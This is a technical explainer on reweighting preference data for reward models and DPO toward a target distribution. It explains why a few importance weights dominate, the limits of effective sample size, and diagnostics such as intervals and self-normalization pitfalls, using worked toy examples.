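# Diagnosing unreliable reweighting when correcting preference data toward a target distribution

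## What does it mean to reweight preference data toward a target distribution?

Preference data is a set of prompts, each paired with two responses and a label that records which response a rater preferred. Developers use it to train language models to give the answers people want. Each dataset contains only certain prompts, responses from certain models or writers, and labels from the raters the developer could hire. Often the developer needs a model for a different mix. Reweighting is an attempt to make the existing data represent that mix, without collecting new labels, by counting some examples more heavily than others. Survey researchers have long adjusted unrepresentative polls this way.

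The source distribution is the one that produced the labelled data, and the target distribution is the one on which the trained model should be accurate.

### How a comparison becomes a training signal

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that links them to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

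$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the justifications for this model and proves that, by one explicit measure and under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of such contests. However, because it gives each response a single score, it cannot represent two groups of raters wanting different things.

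A reward model is a neural network $r_\theta$ that produces these scores. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, its training loss is

$$\ell_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the network scores the winner well above the loser. This is still the standard loss: *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which studies how to weight preference data from mixed sources, trains its reward models with it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to write responses that earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen reference model.

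Rafailov and colleagues cut out the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. The ideal solution of the RLHF problem ties the reward of a response to how much more probable the tuned model makes it than the reference model does. Putting that expression in place of the reward gives

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

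Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained (called the policy in reinforcement learning), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In both methods, the developer minimizes the average loss over the dataset, so the mix of examples affects the trained model.

### The importance-weighting identity

Write $z$ for one example, $p_S(z)$ and $p_T(z)$ for its probability under source and target, and $g(z)$ for any quantity whose target average the developer wants, such as a loss. Then

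$$\mathbb{E}_T[g(z)] = \sum_z p_T(z)\,g(z) = \sum_z p_S(z)\,\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}\,g(z)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_S[w(z)\,g(z)], \qquad w(z) = \frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}$$

The fraction is the density ratio, and its value at a data point is that point's importance weight. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the method to importance sampling, a technique from the early 1950s for computing averages over distributions that are hard to sample. The method multiplies and divides by the source density, so it works only where that density is not zero. Reweighting cannot add a kind of example that the target contains but the source lacks.

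A hypothetical dataset has 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. The developer collected mostly coding prompts but expects users to ask mostly medical questions.

| Prompt type | Source pairs | Source share | Target share | Weight | Raters chose the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 80% |
| Fiction | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 60% |
| Medical | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 30% |

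In the source, raters chose the longer response in 48 + 18 + 3 = 69 of 100 pairs. Under the target mix, the rate should be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.49. Weighting the source pairs alone gives the same rate, (48/3 + 18 + 3 × 5) / 100 = 0.49. However, the ten medical pairs now carry half of the total weight, so changing one of their labels would move the estimate by five percentage points.

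### Why reweighting is worth trying at all

Someone training a reward model may have no reason to use these weights. Suppose the model has a separate length parameter for each prompt type. It can match the 80%, 60% and 30% exactly, and with enough data it will, whether medical prompts make up a tenth of the dataset or half of it. Tian (2024) gives the general argument in *Lecture 3*. For each input, the true label probabilities minimize the expected log loss, so they also minimize the average loss over any mix of inputs.

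A cruder reward model has a single parameter $\theta$ for length, shared across all prompts, and predicts that the longer response wins with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. The best fit on the source gives a probability of 0.69 ($\theta = 0.80$), so the model favors longer responses. The best fit on the target gives 0.49 ($\theta = -0.04$), which is almost no preference for length. On the target, the source fit has an average log loss of 0.78, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair. More source data would not help, because the model already fits the source win rate exactly.

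The cruder model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model as the sample grows without limit, while equal weights are best for a correct model. With moderate samples, the best weights fall somewhere in between. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, in a large set of problems where the model is correct, no method beats ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. Unlike weighted fitting, unweighted fitting does not need the density ratio to have an upper limit. When the ratio does have one, weighted fitting is optimal under certain worst-case forms of misspecification.

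So the case for reweighting depends on how wrong the model is. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that the true human reward generally lies outside the set of functions a reward model can express, though one could argue that a network with billions of parameters is flexible enough to avoid this problem. Under the paper's assumption, as RLHF moves the policy away from the model whose responses the raters labelled, the best fit on the old responses stops being the best fit on the new ones, even with unlimited labels. The paper uses this to explain overoptimization, in which reward scores keep rising while the quality people see stalls or falls.

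DPO has the same weakness. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, which can only raise the probability of the first response by lowering that of the second, or the reverse. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO correctly learns that the first is better than the third, but it can only fit this preference by making the first response more likely and the second, which is the best of the three, less likely. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. If nearly all the comparisons were between the second and third responses, DPO would move the policy in the right direction. The example is too small to show how often this happens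 in large models, but it does show that the mix of comparisons, which reweighting changes, can determine the outcome.

### Prompts, responses and raters

Source and target can differ in their prompts, their responses or their raters. If the raters have no say in which prompts they see, the density ratio splits into three factors, with $a$ standing for the traits of the rater:

$$w = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)} \cdot \frac{p_T(y_1,y_2 \mid x)}{p_S(y_1,y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)}$$

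In the toy dataset, only the distribution of prompts shifts. Such shifts are common in practice, since a company rarely has the same users as the website that gathered the comparisons. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) offers an alternative to weighting. To rank language models for a chosen distribution of prompts, it predicts the result of each contest on each prompt and then averages the predictions over the target prompts.

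Reweighting is easiest when the target distribution is over raters. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a weight from survey research, which is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the rater pool. In the paper's hypothetical example, half the population is quick to see a tweet as offensive and half is slow to, but the slow group makes up two thirds of the rater pool. The slow group therefore gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ (2/3) = 0.75, and the quick group gets 0.5 ÷ (1/3) = 1.5. The population shares come from official statistics or surveys, and the pool shares come from asking the raters. In a simulation with 3,000 tweets, Eckman and colleagues applied the correction by duplicating labels from the under-represented group. For offensive language, this brought the classifier's probability estimates about as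 close to the truth as a representative pool did. For hate speech, where positive labels were rare, it did not clearly help.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, match 1,394 raters to US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. Seven traits with only four categories each would make 16,384 combinations, far more than there are raters, so they match each trait separately. They set up a lottery over panels of 145 raters that fit the US proportions, then use each rater's chance of selection as a weight in DPO. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the responses using principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write, the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%), a small but real gain. The study relied on PRISM, one of the few public preference datasets that record who the raters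 are.

Whole texts are much harder. Almost every response of any length is unique, so nobody can look up its share in the population or count it in the data. If both distributions are language models and the developer can query their probabilities, the ratio is at least computable. Ackermann and colleagues do this, and for a pair of responses the weight is a product of two ratios:

$$w = \frac{\pi_T(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_T(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_S(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_S(y_l \mid x)}$$

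Each of these probabilities is a product of probabilities for individual tokens, the word fragments a language model writes in, so an average difference of 2% per token grows to a factor of about 52 over 200 tokens. When the probabilities are not available, the developer has to estimate the ratio from samples of text, and Kimura and Hino warn that such estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart.

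The density ratio must be estimated when one side of it is human writing, because no one has a formula for the probability that a person would write a given answer. A developer may have labels on human-written responses and want a reward model for synthetic ones, meaning responses that a language model wrote, whoever labelled them. Or the labelled responses may be synthetic and the target human writing, as when a reward model trained on model output has to score what people wrote. For any given response, the density ratios in these two cases are reciprocals of each other, but the problems are not equivalent because the weights apply to different data. In the toy dataset, swapping source and target changes the weights from 1/3, 1 and 5 to 3, 1 and 0.2, so the largest weight drops from 5 to 3.

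### When people label the same pair differently

The three-factor formula has no term for the label because it assumes that the same kind of rater, facing the same prompt and the same two responses, prefers the first with the same probability in source and target. This kind of change, in which the inputs change but the label probabilities for each input do not, is called covariate shift. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) point out in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that without some such restriction, the problem generally can't be solved from source labels alone.

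Suppose the target users in the toy example prefer the longer medical answer 60% of the time, rather than 30% like the source raters. The true target rate is then 0.16 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.64. The weighted estimate is still 0.49, because the weights can only make the source raters' medical judgments count more. The uncorrected estimate of 0.69 would have been closer to the true rate.

Changed labelling of this kind is not rare. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared expert and crowd raters on the same items in two public datasets. The two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of MultiPref items and 8.5% of MT-Bench items, and their majority labels (ties included) differed on 23.6% and 30.5%. Both pools ranked the models in the same order, so a leaderboard would not show these differences, but a reward model trains on the individual labels. Instructions probably affect labels too. *Cultivating Pluralism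 In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked its 3,603 raters in five countries to follow their own opinions, whereas many projects impose a rubric, and there is no reason to expect the same labels from both approaches. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that one person's labels also shift with working conditions, in which case even a perfect match on rater traits would leave a gap.

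Whether a difference between raters counts as covariate shift depends partly on what the data records. A developer can weight crowd-labeled data toward experts only if the dataset also includes expert labels and marks which ones they are. Sana and colleagues have a version of this problem because only 56 of the 145 raters on the panel they drew to resemble US adults were in the United States. Weighting such a pool assumes that a British rater labels as an American of the same age, religion and schooling would. This assumption is plausible for a question about recipes but much less so for one about gun laws.

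Real preference datasets tend to differ in many ways at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared several that nominally measure the same thing. HelpSteer3 has much longer prompts and responses than Anthropic's helpfulness data, and it uses graded judgments from several annotators where Anthropic's uses two-way choices. UltraFeedback takes its preferences from GPT-4. When a reward model trained on one such dataset does badly on another, no one can attribute the failure to any single factor, because these factors vary together. A developer who reweights the texts is correcting one part of the difference and hoping that the rest is small.

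### Where the weights enter

The most direct way to use the weights is to multiply each example's loss by its weight and minimize the weighted average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$, where $\ell_i$ is either the reward-model loss or the DPO loss. This scales each example's gradient by its weight, so an error in the weight directly affects the fitted model.

Weights can also enter through a correction term. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start from a large set of pairs with labels from an AI judge and a small set with human labels. ("Human" here refers to the labels; a language model may have written the responses in both sets.) They compute the ordinary DPO loss $\hat L_{\text{AI}}$ on the large set, estimate from the small set how far the AI labels distort it, and subtract the estimate:

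$$\hat L = \hat L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big\{\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big\}$$

The weights are needed because different models may have written the responses in the two sets, and the distortion has to hold for the large set. They multiply only the difference between the two losses, which is zero wherever the judge and the human agree. An extreme weight on such a pair therefore has no effect, whereas in a weighted training loss it would skew the result.

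The remaining use is to evaluate a policy on pairs that some other model wrote. To estimate how often responses from policy $\pi$ would beat those from a reference policy, a developer can take old labelled pairs from a generating model $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ and weight each outcome by

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

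Xia and colleagues use this weight in a second method, where an AI judge first estimates the win rate and the weighted human labels then correct the judge's error. The researchers then train the policy to maximize the corrected estimate. Because the policy is in the weight's numerator, every training step changes the weights, and weights that were moderate at the start may not stay moderate.

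## Why do a few importance weights come to dominate?

The ten medical pairs in the toy dataset carried half of the total weight because the target gives half of its probability to medical prompts. On average, any group of examples has a share of the total weight equal to its probability under the target, however rarely the source produces it. A few weights therefore dominate whenever examples typical of the target are rare in the source, and with whole texts they become rare very fast.

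### How much of the data is left

If the source covers everything in the target, the weights average exactly 1, because multiplying each source probability by $p_T/p_S$ gives back the target probabilities, which sum to 1. Their variance is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}_S(w) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \sum_z \frac{\big(p_T(z)-p_S(z)\big)^2}{p_S(z)} = \chi^2(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

The last expression is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation for the case where both distributions are language models. The mean weight is 1, so the average squared weight is $1+\chi^2$.

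Practitioners usually turn this spread into an effective sample size (ESS):

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With $n$ equal weights the ESS is $n$, and with one nonzero weight it is 1. In a large sample, the numerator of the ESS approaches $n^2$ and the denominator approaches $n(1+\chi^2)$, so the usable fraction of the data, ESS$/n$, approaches $1/(1+\chi^2)$. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that this limit holds whenever $\chi^2$ is finite.

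In the toy dataset, $\chi^2$ is 0.6 × (2/3)² + 0.1 × 4² ≈ 1.87, so the usable fraction is 1/2.87, or 35%. The weighted estimate is that raters choose the longer response 49% of the time, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The standard error would be 5 points if the 100 pairs were drawn directly from the target. Swapping source and target raises the usable fraction to 47%.

The ESS depends only on the weights, not on the quantity the developer is averaging. In *Annealed Importance Sampling*, Neal (1998) derives it as the right adjustment to the sample size when the weights are unrelated to that quantity, but one of his simulations breaks this assumption. It had 1,000 weighted points and an ESS of 35, which would imply a standard error of 0.16, but a direct calculation gave 0.107. The standard error can also be larger than the ESS implies if the losses vary most on the heavily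 weighted examples. Agapiou and colleagues give a bound that holds in both cases. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the weighted average (with the total weight as divisor) has a mean squared error of at most $4(1+\chi^2)/n$.

### When the log weight is normal

Suppose that, under the source, $\log w$ follows a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, which makes $w$ lognormal. Its mean has to be $-s^2/2$, or the weights would not average 1. A normal variable with mean $m$ and variance $v$ has $\mathbb{E}[e^X] = e^{m+v/2}$. Applying this to $2\log w$, which has mean $-s^2$ and variance $4s^2$, gives

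$$1+\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_S[w^2] = e^{-s^2+2s^2} = e^{s^2}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} \approx e^{-s^2}$$

| Standard deviation of log weight, $s$ | Usable fraction | Share of examples that carry half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 31% |
| 1 | 37% | 16% |
| 1.41 | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.012% | 0.13% |

The last column follows from the distribution of the same weights among target examples. There, $\log w$ is also normal with variance $s^2$, but its mean is $+s^2/2$ instead of $-s^2/2$. Half of the target's probability, and so half of the total weight, belongs to examples above that mean. A source example exceeds it only if its $\log w$ is more than $s$ standard deviations above the source mean.

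### Why text is so much worse

Token probabilities multiply, so the log weight of a response is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the log-ratio between two models at each token has a standard deviation of 0.1, so they usually agree on a token's probability to within about 10%. If the log-ratios are independent across tokens, their variances add. Over 200 tokens, the log weight has variance 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the usable fraction is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

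For a pair of such responses, the variance doubles to 4 and the usable fraction falls to $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, so 10,000 labelled pairs would be equivalent to about 180. If the responses were 1,000 tokens long, with the same close agreement at every token, the usable fraction for pairs would be about two in a billion.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, prove a version that does not need the lognormal assumption. If the token ratios are independent and $\chi_t^2$ is the average divergence at position $t$, then

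$$1 + \mathrm{Var}(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1+\chi_t^2\big)$$

A divergence of 0.01 per token, small enough to look harmless, again leaves 14% of the sample after 200 tokens.

Real tokens are not independent, so assuming independence can make the estimated variance too low or too high. If the target model avoids contractions, the ratio is lower at each one, and a chatty response has many low ratios. Such correlations add to the variance of the log weight through the covariance of every pair of positions, and 200 tokens have 19,900 pairs. An average correlation of only 0.01 would raise the variance from 2 to about 6, and the usable fraction for single responses would drop from 14% to 0.25%. On the other hand, once the opening sentence has settled on a particular proof or recipe, the two models may agree on nearly everything that follows, so later tokens would add little variance. Agapiou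 and colleagues make the general point that extra dimensions do little harm when the later ones matter less and less.

Variation in response length also reduces the usable fraction. *COPC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with responses from older versions of a model, decomposes the variance of a response's gradient without assuming independent tokens, and keeps both the covariances and the random length. Suppose half the responses have 50 tokens and half have 500, with the same 0.1 per token. The usable fraction is then 1.3%, compared with 6.4% if all had the average length of 275, because the long responses supply nearly all the extreme weights.

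Given 14% for single responses, the 2% figure for pairs is a ceiling, and differences between prompts push the true figure lower. If a model writes both responses independently, the average squared weight for pairs on each prompt is the square of the average squared weight for single responses. Averaging those squares over prompts gives at least the square of the average, and strictly more if the models disagree more on some prompts than on others.

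There is some evidence that the simple calculation is about right when the two models are closely related. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. At three points in training, the standard deviation of the accumulated log-ratio grew with the square root of the position, as it would if tokens were uncorrelated. But they compared a model with a slightly older copy of itself, so the result is little guide to comparing human writing with synthetic text, where differences of style could run through a whole response. Even between copies of one model, the weights can become very uneven. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ESS collapsed before training did.

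### How many examples would be enough?

One might conclude that a developer needs about $1+\chi^2$ examples for each one that a direct sample from the target would need. That is often too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under certain conditions the number of examples needed is roughly $e^D$, where

$$D = \mathbb{E}_T[\log w]$$

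is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the source from the target. It is the average log weight among target examples.

The reason is fairly intuitive. If nearly all target examples have weights close to $e^D$, then the source produces them about $e^D$ times less often than the target does. A sample much smaller than $e^D$ will probably contain none of them, and one much larger will contain plenty. More exactly, let $\hat g$ be the weighted average of some quantity $g$, and let $\|g\|$ be the root mean square of $g$ under the target. With $n = e^{D+t}$ examples,

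$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat g - \mathbb{E}_T[g]\big| \;\le\; \|g\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_T\big(\log w > D + t/2\big)}\right)$$

With only $e^{D-t}$ examples, a matching bound makes it unlikely that even the mean weight comes out near 1.

The theorem requires the source to cover the whole target and $g$ to have a finite mean square over the target. For $e^D$ to be a sharp threshold, $\log w$ must also cluster around $D$ among target examples, with a spread much smaller than $D$. Otherwise the probability under the square root stays large until $t$ is large.

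Their main example amounts to flipping a coin 100 times, where the coin is fair under the source and lands heads 70% of the time under the target. The KL divergence is 8.2, so the theorem suggests about 3,700 samples, while the variance-based figure, $1+\chi^2$, is 2.8 million. The log weight has a standard deviation of 3.9 among target samples, so the estimate of 3,700 could be off by a factor of about 50 in either direction.

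For lognormal weights, $D$ is $s^2/2$, and the variance-based figure is the square of the KL-based one. For a pair of 200-token responses, the KL-based figure is $e^2 \approx 7$ and the variance-based figure is $e^4 \approx 55$. But here $s$ and $D$ both equal 2, so the clustering condition fails and neither figure is very reliable as a threshold. For pairs of 2,000-token responses, the condition begins to hold, and the figures are about 500 million and 2 × 10¹⁷, both more human labels than anyone will collect.

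The figures differ so much because $1+\chi^2$ is also the average weight among target examples. A small part of the target with gigantic weights can push that average up enormously, though missing that part would barely change most estimates. In the extreme case the variance is infinite and the estimate still converges. It may do so very slowly, though. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, simulated such a case with two ordinary exponential distributions, and the running mean of the weights still made big jumps after 100,000 draws. (Their Pareto k-hat statistic estimates how heavy the tail of the weights is.)

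Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. Along a sequence of problems that may grow harder, the relative error in the weighted estimate of a probability goes to zero if and only if the weight of a random example from the target event, divided by that probability, becomes negligible compared with the dataset size $n$. When the event is the whole target, this means that a typical target example, if it appeared in the dataset, should not take a noticeable share of the total weight.

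Without the clustering condition, a modest KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, study how many samples it takes to estimate the normalizing constant of the weights, which is the same as estimating their mean. Their guarantee based only on the KL divergence $D$ requires on the order of $e^{cD/\varepsilon}/\varepsilon$ samples for a relative error of $\varepsilon$, where $c$ is a constant. They attribute the difficulty to how much of the target's probability lies where the density ratio is very large. If all of the target's probability lies where the source has no support, no number of samples is enough.

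### The region that the data never shows

Reweighting fails worse when the examples that would have large weights are missing from the data than when they are present. Suppose the target puts 90% of its probability on one region, perhaps a style of answer that the model that produced the labelled data almost never wrote, and only one in 10,000 draws from the source falls there. An example in the region has a weight of 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000, and one outside it has a weight of about 0.1.

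The chance that $n$ draws all miss a region with source probability $q$ is $(1-q)^n$. For 1,000 draws this is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%.

| Draws from the region, out of 1,000 | Chance | Mean weight | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.1 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 18.1 | 2.0 |

Usually the dataset contains no examples from the region, so all the weights are equal and the ESS is 100%. The true usable fraction is $1/(1+\chi^2)$ = 1/8,100, or 0.012%, so 1,000 draws are equivalent to about an eighth of one target example. The weights average 1 across many repetitions of the experiment, but no single dataset of this size has a mean anywhere near 1. If the developer then collects more data and it includes one example from the region, the ESS falls from 1,000 to about 1. The correction was already useless before this drop, even though the new data appears to have ruined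 it.

Here $e^D$ also underestimates the number of draws needed. The KL divergence $D$ is about 8, which gives an estimate of about 2,900 draws, but a sample of that size misses the region three times out of four. Among target examples, the log weight is either 9.1 or −2.3, so it does not cluster around its average, $D$. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes 30,000 draws, and estimating the mean weight to within about 10% takes about 800,000.

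Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar example. Their source is uniform over $N$ points, and their target puts slightly more than half of its probability on one of them. Until that point is sampled, every observed weight is exactly one half. Capping large weights or pulling them toward equality cannot help in such cases, because the data contain no large weights.

### Why self-normalization hides the low mean

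A mean weight of 0.1 ought to be a loud alarm, since the correct value is 1. Most developers never see it, because they divide by the total weight:

$$\hat g_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g(z_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is self-normalized importance sampling. It is useful because the density ratio is often known only up to a constant factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Vehtari and colleagues note that normalizing introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but often lowers the variance.

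However, self-normalization also cancels the error when the mean weight is ten times too small, because that error is a constant factor too. Suppose that raters choose the longer response 80% of the time outside the missed region and 30% of the time inside it. The true target rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%. When the sample misses the region, the plain weighted estimate is around 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, which is wrong but noticeably odd. The self-normalized estimate is around 80%, a plausible number that is just the uncorrected rate in the source. If one example from the region does appear, it takes 99% of the weight, and the estimate jumps to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, depending on that example's label.

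Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this is a general problem. Let $g$ be 1 on examples whose log weight is well below $D$ and 0 elsewhere. If the log weights cluster around $D$, the true average of $g$ under the target is small. But if the sample is too small, the self-normalized estimate will very probably be exactly 1, because every example in the sample will have a log weight well below $D$.

Training is also insensitive to the overall scale of the weights, even if the developer never normalizes them. If the loss has no separate penalty term, multiplying every weight by ten multiplies the loss by ten but doesn't change which parameters minimize it, so the fitted reward model is the same whether the weights average 0.1 or 1. The effective sample size (ESS) doesn't depend on the scale of the weights either.

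One partial remedy is to measure the spread of the weights around their known mean of 1 instead of the sample mean. *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling* (2018) does this for cases where every sampled ratio is close to zero, which makes the ordinary variance estimate close to zero too. In the missed-region example, it raises the estimated variance from 0 to 0.81. That would alert the developer to a problem but not show how large it is, since the true variance is about 8,100. The method also requires the density ratio, including its normalizing constant.

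Neal ran into this problem with a target that had two separate peaks. His method, which reaches the target through a series of intermediate distributions, found the larger peak in only 27 of 1,000 runs, though that peak held two thirds of the probability. He calculated that a batch of 100 runs would miss it entirely about 7% of the time. To imitate such a batch, he took the first 100 runs that ended in the smaller peak. Their self-normalized estimate of the mean was 0.992, with a reported standard error of 0.017. The true mean was −1/3, almost 80 standard errors away. The average weight was only 31% of its correct value, which Neal could tell because he had built the example and knew the normalizing constant.

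## What can the weights themselves reveal?

Outside a constructed example like Neal's, a developer usually has only a list of weights, one for each labelled pair. Several checks need only these weights, or the weights and the losses. The checks take almost no compute, but they often disagree because they measure different properties of the weights.

### What the effective sample size leaves out

The effective sample size (ESS) has two origins. The survey statistician Leslie Kish used it to work out how much precision a poll loses when some respondents count more than others. Augustine Kong derived it for importance sampling in a 1992 technical report. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, filled in the missing steps of Kong's derivation and concluded that it takes too many approximations for the result to be even a reasonable estimate. (They could find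 the last step nowhere except in a 2010 blog post by Robert.)

Kong's starting point was sensible. The true ESS should be $n$ times the variance of an average over $n$ target examples, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. The second variance has no closed form, so Kong approximated it. Let $\mu$ be the target average of the quantity $g$. For a large sample,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{SN}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[w\,(g-\mu)^2\big] = \frac{1}{n}\Big\{(1+\chi^2)\,\mathrm{Var}_T(g) + \mathrm{Cov}_T\big(w,\,(g-\mu)^2\big)\Big\}$$

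Without the covariance term, the ESS is $n/(1+\chi^2)$, which the usual formula estimates from the sample. The covariance is zero if $g$ varies as much among heavily weighted examples as among the rest. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that this term need not be small, but they liked that the resulting measure does not involve $g$.

The covariance can matter a great deal, even in the toy dataset of 100 coding, fiction and medical pairs. The usual formula gives an ESS of 35 in all three of the following cases. For the rate at which raters choose the longer response, the full expression also gives 35, because the outcome varies about equally in all three prompt types and the covariance is therefore close to zero. If one in five coding pairs contains broken code, and no other pairs do, the full expression gives an ESS of 228 for the target rate of broken code. This is more than the number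 of pairs in the dataset, because the source has three times the target's share of coding prompts. If one in five medical pairs contains a wrong dose instead, the full expression gives an ESS of 21 for that rate.

Elvira and colleagues list further problems with the formula. It always gives a value between 1 and $n$, but the true ESS can exceed $n$, as it does for broken code, and is 0 when the variance is infinite. The formula doesn't account for bias, which can be large in small samples. Its derivation also assumes independent draws from a single source, whereas a preference dataset often has several pairs for the same prompt, written by different models. The formula also doesn't depend on where the examples lie. If a developer resamples the data in proportion to the weights and then weights all examples equally, the formula gives an ESS of $n$, even if the new dataset is one pair copied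 $n$ times.

### Should an interval replace it?

In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), Dutta, Liu and Tang argued that ESS is not a general measure of uncertainty. Off-policy evaluation uses data generated by one policy to estimate how well another would perform, for example by using old labelled pairs to estimate a new model's win rate. They point out that the same normalized weights can go with very different errors, since the error also depends on how much the rewards vary. They also note that some evaluation methods are not weighted averages. The direct method, for instance, fits a model of the outcome and averages its predictions over the target, so its error has no fixed relation to the ESS. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting the width of a confidence interval and using simulations to measure coverage, or how often the intervals contain the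 true value.

For a weighted average, the interval is hardly more work than the ESS. Vehtari and colleagues use the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_i \bar w_i^2\,\big(g_i-\hat g_{\text{SN}}\big)^2}, \qquad \bar w_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In the toy dataset, this gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 65% for the rate at which raters choose the longer response. It also distinguishes the cases that the ESS formula does not, giving a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for the broken-code rate of 4% and 6.5 points for the wrong-dose rate of 10%.

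However, the interval comes from the same data as the ESS, so it can't reveal when the data misses an important region. In the earlier example, where 1,000 draws usually miss 90% of the target, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate in only about 0.2% of datasets. A simulation would expose this, but only if the person who wrote it already suspected the region existed.

ESS still has its defenders. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) grants that the formula is accurate only in specific cases, but reports that it generally performs well in practice. The main use there is in particle filters, algorithms that track a hidden quantity with a cloud of weighted samples and have to decide when to resample them. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, explain why it is useful for this:

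$$\sum_i \Big(\bar w_i - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}} - \frac{1}{n}$$

The ESS measures how far the weights are from equal. If someone repeatedly draws pairs of examples at random, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, the ESS is the expected number of pairs drawn until both examples in a pair are the same. Martino and Elvira acknowledge that near-equal weights can also occur in catastrophic cases, such as when every sample lies in one flat tail of the target.

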